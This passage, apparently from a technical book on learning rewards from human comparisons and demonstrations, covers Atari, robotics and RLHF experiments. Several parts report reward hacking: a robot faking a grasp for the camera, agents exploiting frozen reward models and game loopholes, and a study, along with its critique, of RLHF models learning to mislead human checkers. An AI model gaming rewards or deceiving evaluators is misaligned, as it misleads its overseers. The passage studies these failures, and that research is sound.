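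DAgger solves a similar problem in cloning by asking the expert for labels throughout training, and Christiano and colleagues solved theirs by asking for comparisons throughout. Both methods require a person to be available for as long as the agent is learning. Comparisons are easier to supply than DAgger's labels, though, because the rater doesn't have to decide how to steer a car that the agent is driving.

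Even when training goes well, the reward model may be useless for anything else. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze reward models learned from simulated comparisons and used them to train new agents from scratch. In a simulated running task, they increased the first agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps without adding comparisons. The first agent ran better, but new agents trained on its reward model ran worse. Most of the comparisons now came from good running, so the model probably had little data for scoring a new agent's clumsy early attempts.

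In a simpler test with two rooms, the agent was supposed to stay in one room, so it rarely produced clips from the other. A single-network reward model sometimes assigned high rewards to places in that other room. Some of the new agents did substantially better than the first, but almost as many did substantially worse. Averaging five networks removed the problem in this test, since their errors seldom coincided. These were small environments with simple rewards, and it isn't clear that averaging would help as much in harder ones. Finn and colleagues had encountered the same problem with their pouring robot.

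### Showing or judging

Unlike a demonstrator, a rater needs no skill at the task, only an idea of what good performance looks like. Raters still need some preparation. The Atari contractors, for example, had to play each game for five minutes before judging it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) points out that comparisons suit robots with many joints and a body unlike a person's, which people would find hard to control.

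Demonstrations provide much more information per hour than comparisons do. A comparison takes a rater 3 to 5 seconds, which allows 720 to 1,200 an hour, and each choice between two clips carries at most one bit. If one answer in ten is wrong, each choice carries at most about half a bit. Ibarz and colleagues put the total at "only a few hundred bits per hour". Someone playing an Atari game at 15 steps a second records 54,000 actions an hour, each chosen from up to 18. Most of those actions are predictable from the ones before, so they carry far less information than their number suggests, but probably still much more than a few hundred bits.

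However, much of a demonstration shows how to do the task, while comparisons mainly show what the person wants. McKinney and colleagues hold that comparisons contain more information about the reward itself. Watching the commuter take the ring road every morning never revealed whether she cared about travel time or traffic lights. If an agent happened to try both a slow route with few lights and a fast one with many, a single comparison between them would begin to show which mattered to her.

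The main weakness of comparisons is that a rater can only choose between things the agent has already done. In Montezuma's Revenge, two early clips would both show failure, and preferring one of them conveys little about the long series of moves that would succeed, whereas a demonstration shows those moves. Raters can try to help by favouring clips that look like progress, which worked in Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues saw this backfire in other games, where it created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behaviour. To fix this, they combined comparisons with demonstrations.

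Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations when the aim is to do better than people. An agent that perfectly imitates a player can only equal that player, but a rater can still pick the better of two clips when both surpass anything the rater could do, so performance is limited by how well the rater can judge. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues report that agents trained with Deep TAMER, a related method in which a person rates the agent's actions while watching it play, outperformed the people who had trained them.

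### What a judge can miss

Amodei and colleagues reported that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. They solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the raters judge depth. Raters can't see force in a video at all, so Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalties for excessive joint force that the simulated robots' usual rewards include.

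Developers now train chatbots on comparisons between written answers, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so most recent evidence about raters concerns text. This evidence suggests that people's choices are less stable than the 10 percent allowance implies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If each choice independently has the same chance of matching the person's settled preference, that chance is about 80 percent.

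Some of this inconsistency is harmless. Under the Bradley-Terry model, picking an answer four times out of five can be treated as a mild preference for it, and in the same study, people's choices were less stable when they had called their preference slight than when they had called it strong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, object that people sometimes have no preference to measure, since they readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They accept that comparisons work reasonably well when raters understand the question in the same way, have stable views and see a clear difference in quality. These conditions probably hold for judging backflips but often not for judging political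 neutrality.

Systematic errors in people's judgements do more damage than random ones, because collecting more judgements won't average them out. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed over 12,000 votes by people who compared two answers from chatbots with web search. They used a Bradley-Terry model to measure how strongly features of the answers were associated with winning. Citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant citations had almost the same, 0.273. One more unit of irrelevant citations, on the study's normalised scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 57%. Longer answers also tended to win.

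These are correlations, and Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check the citations in a sample of about 800 conversations. Other raters seem to be more careful. In *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers to scientific questions, people clearly preferred citations that supported the claims. The coefficient for length was 0.141, less than half of Search Arena's 0.334. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations and penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list. The bias towards citations therefore depends on the raters and the questions.

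The preference for length is more persistent, though it isn't always a mistake. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters of legal work tended to choose the better of two answers, but about 66 percent of their advantage over guessing was associated with length. A good legal answer may be long because it deals with exceptions. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to reward length itself, just as a cleaning robot might be rewarded for using bleach.

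Training on human approval may make a system better at fooling people, though this is less certain. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check a language model's answer to a question about a long story. People approved 41 percent of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65 percent after it, although the model was right no more often. People had ten minutes to check each program the model wrote, and their approval of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points after RLHF.

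Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the experiment's code. The code cut the stories so short that the language model usually couldn't have known the answer, and the reward model never received the story. Training could therefore reward answers only for sounding right. After they corrected these faults for one version of the story task and switched to a newer language model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they still accept that training for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

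## Demonstrations and comparisons together: nine Atari games, and language models since

In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues tested demonstrations and comparisons on nine Atari games. The team came from DeepMind and OpenAI and included three of the researchers who had worked on the backflip. They hid the game's score from the agent, so it had to learn from recordings of a player, from judgements of its own play, or from both.

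They expected each method to make up for the other's weaknesses. Comparisons would let the agent play better than the human player, which imitation alone can't do. Demonstrations would show the agent parts of the game that it would not find by chance, giving the rater more varied clips to judge. They would also save some of the rater's time.

Six of the nine games came from Christiano and colleagues' experiments. In the other three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), an agent exploring at random rarely finds any reward.

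### Clone, compare, practise

The agent was DQfD, with its mixture of imitation and Q-learning losses, and it learned from the same recordings of an expert game tester that Hester and colleagues had used. A reward model took the place of the game's score. Training went as follows:

1. The agent trains on the demonstrations alone.
2. It plays the game, and a rater compares 500 pairs of clips from this play, each clip 1.7 seconds long.
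3. The reward model trains on the answers, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as for the backflip.
4. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
5. The agent plays 100,000 steps, the rater compares some new clips, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far. This step repeats 500 times.

Because of the first step, the rater starts by comparing clips of an agent that has already learned something from the player. The fourth step is necessary because DQfD's Q-learning losses need a reward for every recorded timestep, and in the first step the untrained reward model outputs only small random numbers. The replay memory stores no rewards. The current reward model scores old timesteps whenever the agent draws them from memory, so correcting the model also changes what the agent learns from its past experience.

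Ibarz and colleagues hid the score by painting it out of every image, and they also withheld the signals that a life or a game had ended. At one point they painted the score out slightly differently in the recordings and in the agent's own play. This mismatch cut the agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. Adding noise during training to make the agent less sensitive to such differences made it play worse.

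In some runs, a program paired each clip from step 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations and automatically labelled the demonstration as the better one. The 500 initial pairs contain 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 comparisons without any work by the rater. Like GAIL, this method rewards behaviour that resembles the expert's. But GAIL compares the learner with the expert throughout training, whereas these labels only rank the demonstrations above the agent's first attempts. Later comparisons can still favour play that is better than the demonstrator's.

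### What each method contributed

Ibarz and colleagues compared four set-ups: imitation alone, comparisons alone, demonstrations with comparisons, and the same combination with automatic labels. They ran each set-up except imitation alone with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. At 750 comparisons an hour, a person would need about nine hours to make 6,800. The demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game.

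In most runs the rater was a program that chose whichever clip had earned more points. The agent therefore received information about the score only indirectly and for less than 1 percent of its experience. The table shows average scores after 50 million steps with 6,800 of these synthetic comparisons. The last column gives DQfD's results when trained on the true score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true score |
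|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

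With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these games, often neither clip in a pair contained any reward, and the synthetic rater rated these pairs as ties. In Hero, extra comparisons made no difference unless the agent also had demonstrations. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the fewest comparisons did better than one with the most comparisons and no demonstrations.

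A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough to improve performance significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set.

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of play. To compare games, they put all scores on a scale from random play to the best result in any set-up. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, the lowest score across the nine games was higher than the median score with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. The saving is partly hypothetical, because a program made most of the comparisons and the hours are what a person would have needed.

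Some of the benefit may also depend on the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used a different one, with 5,500 synthetic comparisons and no demonstrations. It scored about 13,000 on Q\*bert, nearly equal to the combined method's result, and about 10,000 on Beamrider, more than twice the combined method's result. The evidence that demonstrations help is therefore much stronger in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where comparisons alone achieved nothing, than in Q\*bert.

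### Seven games, or eight?

Ibarz and colleagues give three different counts of the games in which their method beat pure imitation. In the abstract they claim seven. In the results they write that it beat imitation in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight of the nine, and that in six games it did so in every condition. In the discussion they again say seven, but specify that this was with about 1,000 comparisons.

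These counts are compatible if they refer to different amounts and kinds of feedback. In that case, eight games show a gain in at least one condition, seven with the smallest number of comparisons, and six in every condition. The games counted in the six and the seven are not named, so this is only the most likely explanation. Seven is a reasonable figure to quote because it doesn't depend on picking the best condition for each game.

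Private Eye is an exception only without automatic labels, when comparisons seriously damaged the cloned policy. With automatic labels, the agent averaged about 52,000, more than the roughly 43,000 that pure imitation had reached in Hester and colleagues' experiments and more than DQfD had scored with the true reward.

### Better than which human?

The combined method beat the demonstrator, a game tester, in Pong and Enduro, and Ibarz and colleagues describe this as superhuman performance. The result shows that an agent can surpass its demonstrator without seeing the score, but this demonstrator was easy to surpass. The tester lost at Pong by an average of eight points. In Enduro the tester's best score was 803, and the agent reached 1,200. Breakout might also count, since the agent's average of 85 is above the tester's best of 79, but scores there varied greatly between runs. In the other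 six games the agent remained far behind the tester.

In Enduro the demonstrations held the agent back. It scored about 1,600 from comparisons alone, and extra comparisons helped only when it had no demonstrations. The cause was probably DQfD's margin loss, which keeps pushing the agent towards the player's choices. When the researchers phased this loss out during training, results improved in Enduro, where the demonstrator was weak, but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which an agent can't explore alone.

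In Breakout, the automatic labels did the harm. Good players open a channel through the wall and send the ball behind it, where it bounces around and breaks many bricks. The tester never did this, and the labels trained the reward model to prefer the tester's play.

The agent did badly at Seaquest in every set-up. The player commands a submarine that has to surface regularly, and the agent never learned to surface. The researchers had removed the boundaries between games, so running out of air carried only a small penalty, and an agent that stayed down had more time to shoot. Comparisons also couldn't show how much more bringing all the divers to the surface is worth. A rater choosing between two clips gives the same answer whether they are worth 11 and 10 points or 100 and 10. The reward model can learn the difference only if its training data also includes clips of intermediate value.

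### When people gave the answers

In some runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning made the comparisons instead of the program. These runs used demonstrations without automatic labels and either 6,800 or 3,400 comparisons. The contractors' answers led to better results than the program's only in Beamrider. Their results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

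The contractors sometimes wanted something different from the game's score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent was sometimes rewarded for dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized the agent for dying, which the game doesn't do, and the agent became passive. A game designer would call these judgments errors, but a reward model can't distinguish them from correct ones. Outside an experiment, the contractors would be the only source of information about the task, and the passive agent would be partly what they had asked for.

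The human raters also made random mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their answers. Ibarz and colleagues reproduced such mistakes with the synthetic rater and found little effect in most games, but a large one in Montezuma's Revenge. The human results are less certain than the synthetic ones because each comes from a single run. People also labelled clips only about every six hours, so the reward model went uncorrected for roughly 1.2 million steps at a time, compared with 100,000 with the synthetic rater.

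### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model used to train one agent to play well could train another without a rater. For each game, they took the reward model from their most successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent from scratch on its predictions.

Learning the task should be easier for a new agent trained with a finished reward model, since the agent is not exposed to the model's early mistakes. But this did not produce significantly better results in any game than training the agent and reward model together, and the results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agent found behaviour for which the model predicted too much reward, so its predicted reward rose dramatically while its true score collapsed.

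The reward models had matched the score reasonably well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25 steps. Ibarz and colleagues suggest that agents exploited this imprecise timing. Suppose a model gives reward when the character comes close to a key, a moment before the game would award points for taking it. An agent could then earn reward repeatedly by approaching the key and backing away, as the boat did by circling its three targets.

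In ordinary training the rater would soon see clips of this behaviour and mark them as bad, and the next version of the reward model would stop rewarding it. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops of this kind during ordinary training, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. Fixing a learned reward in advance may therefore not make it safer, since an agent that can't influence the reward can still search for its mistakes.

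### A demonstration first, then questions

Collecting thousands of comparisons isn't realistic on a physical robot, because practice is slow and people's time is scarce. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues developed DemPref for this situation (*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, 2019). Like Abbeel and Ng, they assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the robot has to learn only a few weights.

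DemPref starts by treating all weights as equally likely, then uses demonstrations to update how likely each one is, under the same exponential model that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers. The robot then generates pairs of trajectories and asks which is better, choosing each pair so that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

Suppose there are two features and only their relative weights matter. The unknown is then a direction on a circle. A perfectly answered question can at best halve the range of possible directions, so it takes three questions to narrow 360 degrees to 45. A demonstration that narrows the range this much saves three questions, and it saves more when there are more features.

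In simulation, with one demonstration and 10 questions, DemPref estimated the weights as accurately as questions alone did after 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task. More demonstrations didn't always help. With the arm, which is hard to control, three demonstrations gave worse estimates than one because they made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

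Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to train a real Fetch robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that a simulated user would get about equally accurate rewards from both methods.

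Participants judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref and said they would rather use it again (p = 0.02 for each). Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. Several of the rewards learned from demonstrations alone put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, and when the obstacle stood closer to the robot in the test, the arm didn't try to reach the goal. But participants did not find DemPref easier to use. The robot needed about 45 seconds to prepare each question, for a total wait of 11 minutes. The study had no group that answered questions without giving a demonstration, so the evidence that the demonstration helps comes from the simulations.

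Even with better controls, there would still be reasons to ask people questions. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they drove themselves, so even a perfect recording of their driving would have taught the car the wrong style.

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved that a robot learns most by collecting demonstrations before asking questions. The robot can use what it learns from the demonstrations to choose its questions, whereas a person's demonstration doesn't depend on what the robot has learned. They also changed how the robot picks its questions so that people can answer them. If a car might merge at any speed between 20 and 30 miles per hour, asking a passenger to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 would split the range in half, but the passenger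 couldn't tell the two speeds apart.

### The same order in language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict text from the internet, which teaches it to write like people but not to do what a user asks.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) took this further step with GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. The researchers drew partly on Ibarz and colleagues' work and used the same sequence. First, 40 contractors helped to build a set of about 13,000 prompts with written answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce the answers. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as closely related to behavioural cloning. Contractors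 then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model on 31,000 more prompts, using the reward model to score its answers.

The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This shows the value of human feedback, but not how much came from demonstrations and how much from comparisons. When the alternative was a model trained only on the demonstrations, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 73 percent of the time, so the comparisons added a good deal. However, most of these judges came from the same group that had supplied the training data.

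As in the Atari experiments, the demonstrations determined what the raters saw. Without training on demonstrations, GPT-3 might continue a question with more questions, and choosing the better of two such texts would teach it little about answering. But most of the texts the raters ranked came from models trained on demonstrations, and only some from models already trained on the reward, so the raters had fewer chances than the Atari raters to catch a model exploiting the reward.

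*Select and Improve* (2026) still treats supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the standard set-up, although its reward depends on whether an answer is right, not on a prediction of a rater's choice. Some developers have since trained models to reason without demonstrations (see the section on AlphaGo Zero).

### Why not learn from the comparisons directly?

A developer could skip the last stage and simply make the answers people preferred in the comparisons more probable. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does this without a separate reward model or practice. Training with a reward model and practice usually works better, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and practising produces no new human judgements.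 The usual argument for practice, that an agent learns to recover from its mistakes, doesn't obviously apply either, because a language model normally can't take back a word.

They first proved that in an idealised case both routes lead to the same place. Leave aside the penalty that developers usually add to keep the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. If r(A) is the reward for answer A, the maximum-entropy policy gives A a probability proportional to exp r(A), as it did for taxi routes. For two answers to the same prompt, therefore,

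log π(A) − log π(B) = r(A) − r(B).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards for two responses. If people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, the best-fitting reward for A is higher by 1, and the best policy for that reward produces A about 2.7 times as often as B. DPO fits the policy directly to the same 73 percent and gets the same policy. The proof assumes that the reward models and the policies can express exactly the same preferences, and that training finds the best fit.

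In practice the longer route worked better. Swamy and colleagues trained language models to summarise text by both routes, using the same fine-tuned starting model, comparisons and training algorithm. On the longer route, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the longer route came out ahead by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points, whether training used all the human comparisons or only a fraction. It also improved a model that had already trained directly on those comparisons.

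They tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of practice prompts hardly helped, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from the amount of extra data. In another test, all the summaries in the comparisons came from a single model, and practice still improved a model that had already trained directly on those comparisons. This is evidence against the idea that reward models make better use of varied data.

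The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, a reward model only has to recognise paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy needs the right direction in every cell. If networks learn simple rules from less data, the reward model will be more accurate than a policy trained on the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning can then use the simple reward model to train a complicated policy. This is also an old argument for inverse reinforcement learning, and it fits Abbeel and Ng's grid, where the reward was much simpler than the policy.

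If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when writing is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases. When the summaries were only two words long, the longer route gained about 1 point at most. It gained nothing when summaries were scored by how many words they shared, in order, with a particular reference summary. A judge has to know the reference to apply this rule, and anyone who knows it can copy it out.

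These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the explanation. But they cover only summarisation, use models that are small by current standards, and rely on another language model as the judge. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

They also proved that a simplified version of a language-model method, similar to the automatic labels in Atari, changes the model, on average, exactly as plain supervised fine-tuning would. In this method, the model writes its own answers, and training treats each human-written answer as better than the model's. Making all of the model's own answers less likely, in proportion to how often it writes them, has no net effect, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The proof doesn't apply to Private Eye, where the labels were used to train a separate reward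 model that then scored millions of steps of practice.

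## Learning from flawed demonstrators: ranked demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues automatically labelled every demonstration as better than the agent's own early play. That is reasonable when the demonstrator is an expert game tester, but most people who might teach a robot are not experts. Demonstrators can be flawed in several ways, and some of these flaws harm imitation much more than others.

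Random mistakes do the least harm. Suppose a player presses the right button in some situation 90 percent of the time and otherwise hits a random one. A network trained on enough of this play learns those probabilities, and if it always takes the most likely action, it presses the right button every time in that situation. A consistent bias does more harm because the network copies it. If a driver always brakes late, so does the clone, and more recordings only make it do so more reliably. Lack of skill is worse still, because the right action may never appear in the recordings. When several people demonstrate, each may do the task well in a different way, but averaging their actions can produce bad ones.

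### Half left, half right

Suppose an obstacle stands in the road, and half the drivers pass it on the left (a steering action of −1) and half on the right (+1). If the policy predicts action a, its average squared error is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1.

The error is smallest at a = 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. Always passing on the right would be safe, but its error is 2, twice as high. The experiment in *ABC* (2022) shows the same effect. The demonstrated actions clustered around −1 and 1, and the cloned policy predicted −0.07.

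The usual remedy is a policy that outputs a probability distribution with several peaks and picks an action from it. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) tested this on real roads, at places where a side road branches off. The swerve rate was 89 percent for a policy trained on squared error and 33 percent for one that could represent several peaks. Each figure comes from only nine passes, though, and overall driving didn't improve, because such places were rare. Diffusion policies, another option, start from random noise and refine it into an action. In an artificial test with separate regions of correct answers, *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports a mean distance of 0.61 to 0.68 for diffusion policies and 4.02 for squared-error cloning.

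In practice, this failure may be less common than the example suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compared ordinary and generative policies on robot benchmarks. It found that the generative ones did better on tasks that need high precision, and that differences between demonstrations mostly don't explain this advantage. Conflicting demonstrations are probably rare because each observation contains so much detail, and there are so few recordings, that two people hardly ever act differently in what the network treats as the same situation.

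### Treating mistakes as noise

Methods that infer a reward usually allow for the demonstrator's mistakes by assuming noisy rationality. The demonstrator picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the action's value and β measures how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows, the demonstrator gets closer to always choosing the best action. If there are two actions and one is worth 2 more, the demonstrator picks the better one 88 percent of the time at β = 1 and 73 percent at β = 0.5. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model applies the same idea to whole routes.

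Noisy rationality describes slips well, but not systematic errors. An observer who assumes it will mistake a short-sighted person's habit for a preference, as with the impatient driver who took the distant parking space. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inferred reward far more than the irrationality itself did.

Adjusting β doesn't solve this. A low β predicts erratic choices, but the short-sighted person makes the same choice every time. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that estimating β helps, but that even a well-tuned value can't always account for systematic bias.

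The model of the person may not have to be exact. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) showed that, under certain assumptions, any improvement to the model makes the inferred reward more accurate. In simulations where those assumptions were likely to hold, small errors in the model caused only small errors in the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) instead tried to learn the bias, using simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate biases from goals, so such methods need extra information or assumptions.

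### Ranking the attempts

A ranking is one source of extra information. Someone who can't do a task well can often still tell which of their attempts went best. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method on this called T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation:

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best.
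2. A program repeatedly picks two demonstrations, cuts a clip of the same length from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked one as better.
3. A reward model trains on these labels, with the same Bradley-Terry loss as for the backflip.
4. An agent trains by reinforcement learning on the finished reward model.

Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, but they yield thousands of pairs of clips. Some of these pairs are labelled wrongly, since a bad run can contain a good moment. In most of the Atari games, the clip from the better run never started earlier than the clip from the worse run, which favours a reward that rises as the player makes progress. T-REX needs no record of the demonstrator's actions, and nobody has to answer questions while the agent practises.

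Ranking demonstrations can help an agent learn to outperform the best of them. Suppose a robot's three recorded runs cover 2, 4 and 8 metres, and someone ranks them in that order. A reward of 1 per metre fits the ranking and gives 16 to a 16-metre run, so an agent trained on this reward will try to run further than 8 metres. An agent trained to imitate the recordings would be penalised for a 16-metre run because it doesn't match them.

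However, the ranking doesn't prove that 16 metres is better than 8. A reward that stops increasing at 8 metres fits the ranking equally well, and so does a reward for leaning forward, if the robot leaned further in the longer runs. A strict ranking rules out the reward that is zero everywhere, which is always a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, but many wrong rewards remain. T-REX relies on the network learning a pattern that continues past the best demonstration.

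### Results against the best demonstration

Brown and colleagues took most of their demonstrations from reinforcement-learning agents at early points in training and ranked them by the true reward. The table shows how far the simulated robots travelled. Each successive stage uses a better set of demonstrations, and the last column shows the distance for an agent trained on the true reward.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | Cloning | GAIL | T-REX | True reward |
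|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, stage 1 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 3 | 89.9 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, stage 1 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, stage 3 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant, stage 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant, stage 2 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

On Hopper, the agent trained with T-REX travelled almost as far as one trained on the true reward, although the best demonstration in stage 1 covered less than a quarter of that distance. T-REX failed on Ant, where even with the much better demonstrations of stage 2 its agent travelled only 7.3, far less than the best of those demonstrations. The agents also received a hand-written penalty for effort, though that penalty alone didn't make them move forward.

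GAIL beat the best demonstration on Hopper too, which an imitator isn't expected to do. Its reward may have favoured staying upright, the bias that Orsini and colleagues later identified.

On Atari, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. The table also includes results from when paid online workers supplied the ranking.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Pairs the workers ranked correctly |
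|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

These results are the best of three training runs, and the demonstrations were very poor. For comparison, Ibarz and colleagues' game tester scored 19,844 in Beam Rider and 101,120 in Seaquest. Surpassing a beginner is much easier than surpassing an expert, so the results show that the method can extrapolate, but not that it can play at a high standard.

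The Q\*bert score is also misleading. The agent scored highly without clearing any levels by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid. None of the demonstrations showed this trick, and the learned reward matched the game's score poorly. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for longer games, whether or not the agent won them.

Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on recordings of human novices playing five games, ranked by score. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, it scored 20,000 against the novice's 4,210. It scored less than half as much as the best novice in Ms Pacman, and nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. Both games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several aims.

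### Rankings that contain mistakes

Brown and colleagues tested how accurate the ranking has to be by randomly swapping neighbouring demonstrations in the first Hopper stage. T-REX performed well until about 15 percent of the pairs were in the wrong order.

The online workers made many more mistakes than that. Six workers judged each pair of videos, and the majority was correct for 59 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Accuracy doesn't fully explain where T-REX succeeded, since it did so on Beam Rider with 63 percent accuracy but failed on Pong with 80 percent.

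For the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues also tried ranking without a judge. They ordered each learning agent's attempts by time, assuming that later attempts were better. In most stages, the results were similar to those from the true ranking. This method should work for any learner that improves steadily, but not for recordings from people who have stopped improving.

### A ranking made with noise

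Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for people to rank demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone with increasing amounts of noise by replacing some of its actions with random ones. In the Atari games, it replaced 2, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of actions, with 20 runs at each level. D-REX ranks the runs with less noise above those with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

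The idea is that whatever becomes rarer as the noise increases is probably something the demonstrator wanted. If a clone stays on the road in most runs without noise but in few with a lot of noise, staying on the road is probably good. If the sky is blue in all the runs, its colour probably doesn't matter.

The demonstrations again came from partly trained agents, and D-REX beat the best of them in eight of nine tasks. The simulated HalfCheetah's return rose from 188 to 973, and the Beam Rider score from 2,216 to 7,220. The Seaquest score rose only from 720 to 801. In Pong, D-REX did worse than the best demonstration, averaging −9.5, while plain cloning averaged 8.6. In Q\*bert, the agent exploited a loophole in the game that gives nearly unlimited points. Excluding Q\*bert, the average gain over the best Atari demonstration was 39 percent.

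A reward that falls as play gets noisier might only measure survival, since noisier players die sooner. Brown and colleagues checked this by training agents that received 1 point for every step they stayed alive. D-REX did better than these agents in every game except Pong.

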